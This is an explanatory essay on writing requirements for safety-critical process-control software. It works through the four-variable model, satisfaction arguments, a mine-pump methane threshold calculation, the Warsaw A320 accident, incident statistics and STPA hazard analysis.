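# Requirements specification for safety-critical process-control software

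## What the specification is for, and what happens when it is wrong

Process-control software reads sensors and drives equipment such as valves, pumps and motors to keep a physical process within safe and useful bounds. Chemical plants, railways, aircraft engines and hospital infusion pumps depend on it. Engineers call it safety-critical when a wrong or missing action could contribute to death or injury.

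A requirements specification states what must be true of the process and how the software must behave, ideally before anyone writes the program. Programmers build from it and testers test against it, so if it is wrong, even careful programmers will build the wrong thing and careful testers will pass it.

### The control loop

*Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) divides a system into four kinds of component. The process is the physical activity under control, such as water gathering in a pit. Sensors measure the process. A controller, here a computer running the software, calculates commands from the measurements, and actuators such as motors and valves carry them out. The sensors then measure how the process responds, and the loop repeats. Disturbances, such as a sudden inflow of water or gas, also change the process, and the controller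 cannot adjust them.

Each component is then a function, in the mathematical sense:

- sensors: (monitored variables, time) → inputs
- controller: (inputs, operators' commands, time) → outputs
- actuators: (outputs, time) → controlled variables
- process: (controlled variables, incoming material, disturbances, time) → monitored variables, and whatever the process delivers

A monitored variable is a real quantity the system must respond to, such as the concentration of methane in a tunnel. A controlled variable is a real quantity the system changes, such as whether a motor is turning. These names follow the software engineer David Parnas. Leveson and colleagues call the measured quantities "controlled variables" and the ones that actuators change "manipulated variables", so anyone reading both literatures could confuse the two meanings of "controlled variable".

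The software has direct contact with very little of this. It receives the methane concentration only as a number from a sensor, which may lag or be inaccurate. Its outputs are requests that the actuator may not carry out. The worked example in the 1992 paper is TCAS II, which warns aircraft crews of an impending collision. Its main actuator is a pilot, who may ignore the advice. The environment, meaning everything outside the software that affects it or is affected by it, therefore includes the devices and the people as well as the process and its surroundings.

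The document therefore has to contain several kinds of statement. A requirement describes what must be true in the world in terms of real quantities, such as that the motor does not run while the methane concentration is above a limit. A software specification describes what the software must do, using only the inputs it receives and the outputs it sets, such as setting the motor output to off when the methane reading passes a certain number. Environmental assumptions connect the two. They are conditions that the specification relies on but the software cannot enforce, for example that the sensor is accurate to within some margin and that the motor actually stops when the output goes to off.

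Leveson and colleagues also want the document to record goals, which need not be fully achievable. One goal of TCAS II is to eliminate near misses. No equipment can guarantee that, so it cannot be a requirement, but engineers can still judge the finished system by how close it comes to meeting the goal.

### Safe and reliable are different things

An accident is an event that kills or injures people or does other serious harm. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with unfavourable conditions in the environment, leads to an accident. For example, a motor running in methane is a hazard, and it leads to an explosion if there is a spark where the mixture of gas and air is right. Engineers try to prevent hazards because luck partly determines whether a hazard leads to an accident. Identifying hazards is a separate discipline. A safety constraint is a requirement that rules out a hazardous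 state or a control action that would cause one. A safe state is a state that the system can hold and in which the hazard is absent, such as when the motor is off.

Reliability is the likelihood that a component does what its specification says for a given time. This definition does not consider harm, so a component can be reliable but unsafe, or unreliable but safe. For example, a gas cut-out that trips twice a day for no reason is unreliable but safe with respect to methane.

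A specification can be dangerous when it omits a necessary limit. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Nancy Leveson gives the example of software that tracked the motion of the Ariane 4 rocket. The software was safe in that rocket, but its owners reused it in Ariane 5, whose first flight, in 1996, ended in an explosion. Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, quote an analysis by Peter Ladkin, who found that the programmers had written the code to meet the Ariane 4 requirements. Nobody carried those requirements over, so the Ariane 5 specification did not state a limit on range that the new rocket then exceeded.

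Leveson argues more generally that a controller acts on a model of the process, and that accidents mostly happen when the model no longer matches the process. If the software registers a stall while the aircraft is flying normally, it will command the correct stall recovery and put the aircraft in danger, even though every component has worked.

### The mine pump

Water seeps into a mine and collects in a sump, a pit at the bottom of the shaft. The software starts a pump when the water reaches a high mark and stops it when the water has fallen to a low mark. Mines also release methane, which the pump's motor may ignite, so the pump must not run when the methane level is high.

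Computer scientists have used this small system as a test case for decades. Mahony and Hayes (1992) formally specified it in *A case-study in timed refinement* and proved that their first step towards a design was correct. The University of Namur's *Case Study* reduces it to a pump, a water sensor and a methane sensor.

The mine pump suits the subject because its two hazards require opposite responses. Running the pump when methane is present risks an explosion, but leaving it off lets the mine flood. A specifier who is unsure therefore can't fall back on "off" as the safe state, as is possible with many machines. A student case study at McGill University sets a separate target for each hazard, using figures invented for the exercise. The mine may lose at most one shift in 100 because the pump fails to run when it should, and the probability of an explosion over the system's lifetime must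 stay below one in ten million.

A formal version makes the conflict clear. *DCSYNTH* (2019), a paper on generating controllers automatically from their specifications, simplifies the pump to a single high-water sensor and a methane sensor, and gives it two rules. The pump must be off in any cycle when there is methane or the water is not high, and the water must never stay high for more than *w* cycles in a row. If methane arrives while the water is high and then stays, the pump has to remain off, and after *w* cycles the water will have been high for too long. No program can therefore keep both rules in a mine where methane may linger indefinitely.

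The solution is to make assumptions about the mine. *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers* (2019) assumes that a leak lasts at most κ cycles, that at least ζ cycles separate one leak from the next, and that roughly ε cycles of unbroken pumping bring the water down. The limit *w* can then be checked by arithmetic. In the worst case, a leak interrupts the pump just before it has finished, so the water stays high for nearly ε cycles of pumping, κ cycles of waiting and another ε cycles of pumping. The software can guarantee any *w* above about 2ε + κ, provided that ζ is longer than ε, so that the next leak does not interrupt the second attempt. If a real leak lasts longer than κ cycles, the mine can flood even though the software follows its specification.

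### How often the specification is at fault

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving control systems in its booklet *Out of control* (2003). According to FMLink's summary, *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the incidents, and changes made after the system had gone into service were the primary cause of 20%. Design and implementation accounted for 15%, operation and maintenance for another 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

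The sample is so small that 44% is 15 incidents, and reclassifying one would change the share by three points. HSE did the analysis for the 1995 edition and did not revise it in 2003, so the incidents are more than thirty years old. They concern control systems as a whole, not just software. HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness and used cases that straightforward precautions would have prevented, so they should not be treated as a random sample.

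In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the project's working methods that made the mistake likely.

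About half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo) were behavioural, meaning that the function was present but did the wrong thing. The main human mistake behind these faults, and behind omitted operations and wrong limit values, was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. Errors unrelated to safety more commonly originated in the design phase.

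Lutz's results include many misread requirements and many wrong ones, which are different failures. The sample is probably also skewed toward misunderstandings about the system, because it consists of errors that survived until system testing, and programmers tend to catch coding slips earlier, when they test single modules. Testing caught these errors on two spacecraft from one laboratory, and none of them caused an accident.

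Prokop's later NASA review, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, does cover failures in service. It examines 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. The software produced wrong output in 85% of the incidents and stopped producing output in only 15%. This matters when planning a backup, because a simple timer can detect a computer that has stopped but not one that keeps giving wrong commands. Traditional programming mistakes accounted for 18% of the incidents (the abstract gives 16%), and compilers and operating systems for none. Prokop judged that extra code to handle situations nobody had provided for would have averted 40% of the incidents.

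Prokop does not treat that 40% as the share of missing requirements. On their first deployment, in 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line, and it is debatable whether a requirement about the date line or a realistic test flight would have been the better way to find the problem. Prokop thinks that requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many of these errors, and classes 16% of the incidents as things no project could reasonably have known. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, likewise report that engineers go on discovering requirements after deployment. Prokop acknowledges that the categories are subjective, and the study could include only incidents with credible documentation, which probably favours the famous ones.

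*FAIL* (2024), the newest count, used language models to collect software failures from news reports and sort them by cause. It found contributing factors from system design in 95% of failures and from operation in 75%. These figures are of limited use here because "design" in that scheme does not separate wrong requirements from wrong code, and only 15% of the failures involved software that acts on physical equipment.

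Some counts, however, attribute few failures to requirements. In *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data*, Wallace and Kuhn (1999) classified 342 software failures that led manufacturers to recall medical devices between 1983 and 1997. They attributed 43% to faulty logic, 24% to calculation and 4% to requirements. But the recall records seldom included the source of a fault. When a device misbehaved because two events had coincided, Wallace and Kuhn often could not tell whether the specification had omitted the case or the programmers had mishandled it. They classified most such failures as logic faults, so 4% is roughly a lower bound on the share caused by requirements.

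Changes made later are a rival explanation. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a US Food and Drug Administration study of device recalls from 1992 to 1998, in which 192 of the 242 recalls for faulty software, almost 80%, came from defects introduced during maintenance. HSE's figure for changes after commissioning was 20%. The two samples are too different for the gap to mean much, but either figure is a reason not to treat the specification as finished when the system starts up.

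Johnson and Holloway doubt this way of counting. They compare two studies of bug reports. Otto Vinter attributed 24% of more than 1,000 reports to requirements, while Boris Beizer attributed 8% of more than 16,000 to them. Johnson and Holloway think the results differ because Vinter used nine broad categories and Beizer used several dozen. They also warn that in hindsight one can always write a requirement that would have prevented an accident.

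Their own case is a passenger jet that lost its right engine soon after take-off from Launceston, Australia, in 2002, when both channels of the engine's electronic controller failed. One channel had a memory error that would have been less likely if the unused memory had been filled with a different pattern. An investigator could call that a missed requirement. The other channel had cracked solder joints. Both channels used the same resistor packs, so they shared a weakness that had nothing to do with software. The Ariane 5 explosion is just as hard to classify. Ladkin blames the requirements, while Prokop's table lists it as a programming error with no code missing.

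Leveson takes the strongest position of anyone here. She writes that, of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years, none came from programmers wrongly implementing requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This claim is hard to refute because it covers only complete requirements, and a determined reader can find something missing from almost any set.

Her argument about testing is stronger because it does not depend on how the accidents are classified. Testing checks whether the software agrees with its specification, and formal verification proves that agreement mathematically. Neither will reveal that a mine pump's specification assumes shorter methane leaks than the mine produces. As a partial solution, Prokop proposes reserving some testing for abnormal situations and running it with real sensors and hardware. This can expose cases that nobody wrote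 down, but only after the system has been built.

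## Stating what must hold in the world and what the software must do

The mine's safety depends on how accurately the methane reading reflects the amount of gas present, and on whether the motor stops when the software sets its output to off. In the 1990s, the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a way to write down these relationships and check them before building the system.

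### The satisfaction argument

Jackson and Zave separate statements about how the world is from statements about how somebody wants it to be. "A motor without power stops" is domain knowledge, true whatever the software does. Requirements and software specifications both express wishes, but a specification covers only what the software can do on its own. Van Lamsweerde argues in *From Worlds to Machines* that the difference between facts and wishes matters because engineers can negotiate or weaken a requirement but not a fact.

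Environmental assumptions here include three kinds of domain knowledge, some more reliable than others. Laws of physics always hold. A hypothesis such as "nobody uses the handbrake below −50°" usually holds. An expectation about people, such as "the driver presses the accelerator in order to start", may need a written procedure or training to make it hold.

The satisfaction argument joins the pieces:

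{specification, assumptions, domain properties} ⊨ requirement

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the requirement is true in every situation where all the statements on the left are true. Those statements must also be consistent, because contradictory statements entail any requirement, whether or not the mine is safe.

Van Lamsweerde's example is a car that releases its own handbrake:

- Requirement: when the engine speed rises, the handbrake releases.
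- Specification: when the input *motor.Regime* is "up", the software sets the output *handBrakeCtrl* to "off".
- First assumption: *motor.Regime* is "up" exactly when the engine speed is rising.
- Second assumption: *handBrakeCtrl* is "off" exactly when the handbrake is released.

Replacing each variable in the specification with the physical fact it stands for gives the requirement, so the argument is valid. But the requirement is only a means of making the brake release when the driver wants to set off. Showing that it achieves this takes a second argument, which also assumes that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. Switching on the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the car could release its handbrake when the driver has no intention of moving, even though the first argument is still valid.

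A valid argument identifies the premises to check but does not show that they are true. To check them, van Lamsweerde negates each assumption, asks what could make the negation true, and keeps asking until the causes are concrete enough for experts to judge how likely they are. In the handbrake example, this identifies the air conditioning as a possible cause, and the designers can then choose another trigger, such as a button.

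### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. A pilot and a passenger died. Van Lamsweerde, following Jackson, suggests that the braking logic relied on the false assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. When tyres aquaplane, or slide on a film of water, the aircraft can be moving without its wheels turning. The actual logic was more complicated, and the load on the landing gear mattered at least as much as the turning of the wheels.

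Some braking devices are dangerous in flight, so the aircraft has to lock them until it has landed. No sensor measures "landed" directly. The A320 used other signals in its place:

- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, extended only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes.
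- The thrust reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, worked only once the wheels on both gears were turning at more than 80% of a reference speed that the computer calculated.

The crew had heard a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed. They also had a tailwind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left gear nine seconds and 755 metres later. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the left leg had not compressed "to the extent understood by the aircraft computer as the actual landing". Until it did, the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes started about four seconds after that.

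According to Leyman's (1996) reconstruction in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes at 149 knots. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both shock absorbers. Even with the wings level, braking would have started about four seconds late. The light load and standing water also made the tyres aquaplane, so the wheels did not spin up and the alternative signal for the spoilers failed too. Excess speed on a wet runway could therefore prevent both signals, although they looked like independent evidence of a landing.

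This logic assumed that the signals are present if and only if the aircraft is on the ground. The claim that they are present only when the aircraft is on the ground protects against reverse thrust in flight, and it held at Warsaw. The claim that failed was that they are present whenever the aircraft is on the ground, which protects against running out of runway. Engineers also have to check the assumption about the mine pump's sensor in both directions, because a methane reading that is too low risks an explosion and one that is too high risks a flood.

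Factors other than the logic also contributed to the accident. Leyman calculates that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop and had 2,830. If one main gear and the nose gear had been enough to start the braking sequence, as on the Airbus A330 and A340, it would have needed 2,745 metres. (Leyman's discussion quotes 2,510 metres, but in the accompanying table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning.) Keeping to the airline's limits for speed and tailwind, with the wings level, would have reduced the distance to 2,225 metres. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) note that the official report gave the pilots' decisions and behaviour as the probable cause, but argue that its conclusions should also have included the position of the embankment and the runway surface.

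### The four-variable model

In the handbrake example, a single line covers everything between the engine and the software. Parnas and Jan Madey published a model in 1995 that separates the links between the two, so each statement has a definite place. The model's ideas go back to a 1978 requirements document for the US Navy's A-7 aircraft, and engineers used the model in the 1990s to redesign the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario.

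The model has four sets of variables. For the pump they are:

- monitored variables (*M*): the true methane concentration and the true water level
- input variables (*I*): the numbers that the software reads
- output variables (*O*): the values that the software writes
- controlled variables (*C*): whether the motor is actually running

Five relations connect them. A relation is a set of pairs, and each pair records a combination that can occur or that the engineers accept.

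- NAT, between *M* and *C*, contains what nature and the surroundings allow, such as how fast methane can rise.
- REQ, also between *M* and *C*, contains what the requirements accept. Engineers often write it as tables.
- IN, between *M* and *I*, describes the sensors and the electronics behind them.
- SOFT, between *I* and *O*, describes the software.
- OUT, between *O* and *C*, describes the actuators.

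NAT, IN and OUT are therefore the environmental assumptions, SOFT is the software specification and REQ is the requirement.

In *Software Cost Reduction*, Heitmeyer describes how engineers first write NAT and REQ as if the system could measure and act perfectly, then use IN and OUT to add the tolerances. Heitmeyer's example is a reactor with three sensors for water pressure. If each sensor must be within 1 psi (pound per square inch) of the true pressure *p*, then IN contains |*p* − *w*ᵢ| ≤ 1 for each reading *w*ᵢ. If only their average must be that close, IN contains |*p* − (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)/3| ≤ 1. The second version is much weaker because one sensor could read 30 psi too high while another read 30 psi too low. Software that used a single sensor would therefore be sound only under the first version.

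Relations are used instead of functions because a function gives exactly one result for each input, and a real device may not. *Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model* (Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum, 2015) gives the example of an 8-bit converter that turns 0 to 5 volts into a whole number. With an accuracy of ±0.02 volts, an input of 2.49 volts may come out as 126, 127 or 128. Conversely, a reading of 127 may mean 2.47, 2.49 or 2.51 volts.

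Parnas and Madey first require REQ to be feasible. It must cover every state of the environment that NAT allows, and for each of those states it must accept at least one result that NAT also allows. The software is then acceptable if

NAT ∩ (IN ; SOFT ; OUT) ⊆ REQ

The semicolons chain the relations, from the real quantity through the sensor, the software and the actuator to the effect. The condition is that every physically possible effect the chain can produce must satisfy REQ. This is the satisfaction argument written in terms of sets.

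Patcas and colleagues show that this condition is too weak. It forbids wrong responses but does not require a response, so a system that never does anything passes. A program that crashes on some readings can also pass. Suppose the software doubles the converter's reading and stores the result in 8 bits, which can hold nothing above 255. At the maximum voltage of 2.49, the ideal reading is 127, which doubles to 254 and fits. But the converter may deliver 128, which doubles to 256 and overflows. If the program then crashes, it produces no output and so adds no forbidden pair to the set. Patcas and colleagues call the old condition "angelic" because it assumes that hardware errors will be favourable. Under their stricter condition, the chain must deliver a result in every state that REQ covers, whatever the sensor error, and REQ must accept every result that the chain could deliver. They also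 tighten feasibility, so that REQ may accept only what nature permits.

### When no software can meet the requirement

Some combinations of requirement and hardware defeat every possible program. Patcas and colleagues prove exactly when this happens. Given a feasible requirement, acceptable software exists if and only if two things are true:

1. The sensors produce some reading in every state that REQ covers.
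2. For every reading *i* there is an output *o* such that, for every true state *m* that could have caused *i* and every effect *c* that *o* could have, REQ accepts the pair (*m*, *c*).

The software cannot tell apart two states that give the same reading, so it needs one output that is right for both. The second condition involves the sensors and actuators together, so engineers cannot in general choose them separately.

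The paper's example is a reactor's pressure trip, which shuts the reactor down. The trip must be on at 2,450 units or more and off at 2,400 or less. In between, it must stay as it was, so that a jittery sensor does not switch it back and forth. The converter drops fractions and may be off by up to 5 units either way, so a reading of 2,395 can come from any pressure from 2,390 to just under 2,401. If the trip was already on, REQ requires it to turn off at pressures up to 2,400 and stay on just above 2,400. Neither output is right for the whole range, so no program can comply. The same problem arises near 2,450.

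Engineers can buy better hardware or relax the requirement. Patcas and colleagues relax it and use the condition to find the smallest tolerances that work. In their version, a trip that is on may stay on until the pressure has fallen to just below 2,390, and a trip that is off may stay off until the pressure has risen to 2,460. The software then turns the trip off for readings below 2,395, turns it on for readings of 2,455 or above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This software specification comes directly from the check.

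Choosing the tolerance still requires engineering judgement. An equally small change would have allowed the trip to come on early, between 2,440 and 2,450. The two options are mathematically equally good, but an early trip may shut down a healthy reactor, while the other option lets the pressure exceed its original limit. Patcas and colleagues say that domain experts would have to approve the relaxed requirement. Their analysis leaves out time, although the model can include it if each variable becomes a function of time. The mine pump needs this because the gas level keeps rising while the system reacts.

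### The methane threshold

The motor must be off before the true methane concentration reaches 1.5%. The software can act only on a measured reading, so the specification must set a lower shutoff threshold for that reading. The figures below are illustrative. The contactor is the electrically operated switch that cuts power to the motor.

| Statement | Illustrative figure | Relation |
|---|---|---|
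| Motor off before methane reaches | 1.5% | REQ |
| Fastest rise in methane | 0.02 percentage points per second | NAT |
| Sensor error | 0.1 percentage points | IN |
| Sensor lag | 10 seconds | IN |
| Wait for the next sample | 1 second | SOFT |
| Processing | 1 second | SOFT |
| Contactor opens | 1 second | OUT |

Let *T* be the reading at which the software switches the motor off. In the worst case the sensor reads 0.1 points too low, so the true concentration is already *T* + 0.1 when the sensor is exposed to the gas that will produce a reading of *T*. The motor stops up to 13 seconds later. By then the methane has risen by another 13 × 0.02 = 0.26 points. The requirement holds if

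*T* + 0.1 + 0.26 ≤ 1.5, which gives *T* ≤ 1.14%

With a threshold of exactly 1.14%, the motor would stop just as the gas reached the limit. With a threshold of 1.1%, it stops by the time the gas reaches 1.46%, which is 0.04 points below the limit. The software specification can now require the output to go to off within 2 seconds of the reading reaching 1.1%. The other 11 seconds of delay, the sensor error and the rate of rise are assumptions about the environment.

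The spare 0.04 points cover only 2 more seconds of delay, so a sensor whose lag has grown from 10 to 12 seconds uses them all. With a lag of 20 seconds, the motor could still be running when the gas reaches 1.66%, and the threshold would have to come down to 0.94%. The margin is also used up if the gas rises much faster than 0.023 points per second. At 0.03 points per second, the motor could run until the gas reaches 1.59%. At about 0.11, the calculated threshold falls below zero, so no threshold is usable and the mine needs a faster sensor, better ventilation or a motor that cannot ignite gas.

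The margin also reduces the time available for pumping to prevent flooding. If the sensor reads 0.1 points too high, the software stops the pump when the true concentration is only 1.0%, or less if the gas is clearing and the reading lags behind. A requirement to pump whenever methane is below 1.5% would therefore be impossible to meet, for the same reason as the original reactor trip. The requirements must leave a band in which the motor may be on or off, and the flooding calculation must allow for the pumping time lost in that band.

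### Recording the assumptions

A reader of the program cannot tell that the 1.1% depends on four environmental assumptions: the rate of rise, the sensor's error, its lag and the contactor's delay. Unless the document records this, someone who later fits a cheaper sensor cannot know that its lag matters. *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (Lempia and Miller, 2009), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how to record assumptions. Its main example is the thermostat of an Isolette, an incubator for newborn babies.

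1. For each monitored and controlled variable, write down the type, range, precision and units.
2. Give the rationale for each assumption, so that others can judge whether it can change.
3. File each assumption under the outside entity that it constrains. If it involves several, make one of them responsible for it.
4. Give each monitored variable a status, such as valid, unknown or stale, with one value for each different behaviour the system needs. The status must start at a value that prevents use of the variable until the system has sensed it at least once.

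The record for the mine's methane might look like this:

| Field | Methane concentration | Rise in methane |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Real number | Real number |
| Range | From 0% to above 1.5% | At most 0.02 |
| Units | Percent by volume | Percentage points per second |
| Accuracy | ±0.1 percentage points | Not applicable, since this is a limit |
| Rationale | The error lowers the threshold by 0.1 points | Over 13 seconds, the rise lowers the threshold by 0.26 points |
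| Responsible | Sensor and its calibration | Mine ventilation |
| Status | Valid, unknown or stale; unknown at start-up | None, since the software does not rely on measuring it |

The range matters because a sensor that cannot read above 1% would never trigger the cut-off. The lag needs a definition as well as a number. A typical sensor approaches a new value gradually, and suppliers quote the time it takes to register some fraction of a sudden change. If the 10 seconds were the time to register only half the change, the reading could lag steadily rising gas by more than 14 seconds, and a cut-off threshold of 1.1% would be too high.

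The thermostat's deadline is calculated in much the same way as the pump's. Lempia and Miller assume that a properly shut incubator warms or cools by at most 1°F per minute. If the thermostat switches the heater within 6 seconds, the temperature changes by at most 0.1°F, the smallest change the sensor can measure. They list the assumption about the rate under the incubator as a whole because it does not concern the sensor or the heater alone.

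They also advise engineers to rely on as few assumptions as possible. The thermostat assumes that the lower temperature setting is always at least 1°F below the upper one. A mechanical dial can be built to guarantee this. If a later model has a keypad, a nurse could type the two numbers in the wrong order, so the software would have to check them. If the assumption is written down, the keypad's designers can learn this before they build it.

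Lempia and Miller divide the software's work into three parts. The first reconstructs the monitored variables from the inputs, the second applies the rules in REQ to the reconstructed values, and the third turns the results into outputs. A new sensor affects only the first part. But the division works only if REQ already allows for error and delay. Copying the pump's 1.5% limit into the software would let the motor run until 1.86%. To prevent this, Lempia and Miller add a last step in which engineers check that the devices' delays and errors, plus the computing time, fit within what the requirement allows.

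In their own check, they mistake milliseconds for seconds. The thermostat's input takes up to 0.20 milliseconds and its output 0.60, but they add these up to 0.8 seconds. That leaves the software 5.2 of its 6 seconds, when it has almost all 6. This mistake only makes the deadline stricter. The opposite mistake, entering a sensor lag of 10 seconds as 10 milliseconds, would raise the pump's calculated threshold from 1.14% to about 1.34%.

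## Finding the hazards and turning them into safety constraints

The threshold calculation started from an existing requirement that the motor be off before methane reaches 1.5%. That requirement is obvious in a mine, but many others are not, and calculating sensor error will not reveal requirements that nobody thought of. Engineers therefore search for hazards systematically and turn each one into a safety constraint.

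### Deviations and failures

The process industries mostly look for hazards with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team that knows the plant goes through the drawings section by section and combines each quantity, such as flow or pressure, with a short list of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, other than, and often early and late. For "no flow" in the mine pump's discharge pipe, the team asks what could stop the water, what would happen next and what protection exists. For "reverse flow", they consider whether water could run back down the pipe when the pump stops. Where the protection looks weak, the team records a follow-up action.

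A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as "the motor runs in high methane", and works down through its possible causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, such as the software leaving its output on or the contactor's contacts welding together. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, such as the failure of a methane sensor and of its backup. If the basic events are independent and have known probabilities, the analyst multiplies the probabilities at AND gates and, when the events are rare, adds them at OR gates as an approximation.

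*An STPA Primer* (2013) classes both as chain-of-events methods, because they assume that each failure or deviation leads directly to the next. Software fits this assumption badly. In *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) complain that many fault trees contain a box labelled "Software Fails". The label is useless to a designer, because software involved in an accident has usually done exactly what its engineers intended.

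### The batch reactor

One example is an accident in England that the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser that removed the reactor's heat. The specification required the software to sound an alarm and leave its outputs unchanged if a fault appeared in the plant.

One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze its outputs. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low flow while the reaction gave off heat. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

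Every component had worked as specified. The rule probably looked cautious, since a plant in a steady state tends to stay there if left alone, but this plant was between two states. Control Global's *Lessons from Texas City* gives the missing constraint as water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst is added. That is too weak because some water was flowing, so the constraint has to require enough water to remove the heat.

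A HAZOP team could have found this accident by examining "less flow" in the cooling-water pipe, but only if it had considered the computer's fault rule as a possible cause. The same rule would be just as bad for the mine pump, because freezing the outputs would keep the motor running as methane rose, or keep it off as the mine filled with water.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem, so it covers accidents in which no component fails. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to a loss.

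A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system are unwilling to accept. For the mine:

- L-1: people are killed or injured
- L-2: the mine or its equipment is damaged
- L-3: the mine loses production

The team then lists the hazards and notes which losses each could cause:

- H-1: the pumping system can ignite gas while methane is at 1.5% or more (L-1, L-2, L-3)
- H-2: water has filled the mine's reserve space (L-1, L-2, L-3)

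A hazard must be something the designers can prevent. The designers of a nuclear plant can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it to a town. Likewise, "methane is high" is not a hazard of the pumping system if someone else is responsible for ventilation. "The methane sensor has failed" is not a hazard either, because it is only one cause of H-1, and a team that starts from one cause tends to overlook others. H-1 leaves out whether the motor is running, so the designers can still choose a motor that cannot ignite gas.

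Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, which the team can refine later. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in any hazard description, since the list is meant to define what unsafe means.

Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint:

- SC-1: the pumping system must not be able to ignite gas while methane is at 1.5% or more (H-1)
- SC-2: water must not fill the reserve space (H-2)
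- SC-3: if water does fill the reserve space, nobody may be in the mine (H-2)

SC-3 is there to limit the harm if SC-2 is broken.

### The control structure

Next the team draws a diagram of who controls what, with the most authority at the top. In the mine, a shift supervisor can order people out and can switch the pump controller on or off. The controller commands the motor, which moves the water. Commands go down the diagram and feedback comes up. A downward arrow means only that someone can send a command, not that the receiver will obey it.

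Responsibilities determine what feedback the design needs. The software must keep the motor off in high methane, so it needs a methane reading. The supervisor must get people out before the water fills the reserve, so the supervisor needs to know how much space is left. A switch at the high mark shows only that the water has passed the mark. The diagram has already shown that the specification lacks a requirement for a level gauge, or at least for a clock that starts when the water reaches the high mark and estimates the remaining space from an assumed inflow.

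### Unsafe control actions

The team then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could cause a hazard:

1. The controller does not give the command.
2. The controller gives the command.
3. The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The fourth way does not apply to "start pump" and "stop pump" because they are momentary commands. A pump that runs for too long therefore appears in the table as a missing or late stop. If the team treated the output as one continuous "run" command, the same cases would appear under the fourth heading.

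| Unsafe control action | Kind | Hazard | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-1: does not start the pump when the water reaches the high mark | Start not given | H-2 | C-1: start the pump when the water reaches the high mark |
| U-2: starts the pump while methane is at 1.5% or more | Start given | H-1 | C-2: do not start the pump while methane is at 1.5% or more |
| U-3: starts the pump too late to keep the water out of the reserve's last space | Start too late | H-2 | C-3: start the pump soon enough that the reserve never fills |
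| U-4: does not stop a running pump when methane rises to 1.5% | Stop not given | H-1 | C-4: stop a running pump when methane rises towards 1.5% |
| U-5: stops the pump while the water is at or above the high mark | Stop given | H-2 | C-5: do not stop the pump while the water is at or above the high mark |
| U-6: stops the pump so late that the motor is still running when methane reaches 1.5% | Stop too late | H-1 | C-6: give the stop early enough that the motor is off before methane reaches 1.5% |
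| U-7: does not stop the pump when the water has fallen to the low mark | Stop not given | H-3 | C-7: stop the pump when the water has fallen to the low mark |

U-7 did not match either of the original hazards. Running dry can overheat and wreck a pump, but the team had not listed this as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas regard an unsafe action that matches no listed hazard as a sign that one may be missing, so the team added H-3: the pumping system runs without water (L-2, L-3).

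The table describes the true state of the mine, not the software's record of it. If the software started the pump because its methane value was wrongly low, that error would be a cause of U-2, and causes belong in the next step. Because the constraints also refer to the true state, each still needs a satisfaction argument to become a software specification. For C-6, that argument is the calculation behind the 1.1% threshold. An engineer who later wants to raise the threshold can trace it through C-6, U-6 and H-1 to the loss of life in L-1.

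An entry stays in the table even when a safeguard already exists. U-4 would stay even if the mine had a separate gas cut-off, because STPA covers the worst case, in which the cut-off also fails.

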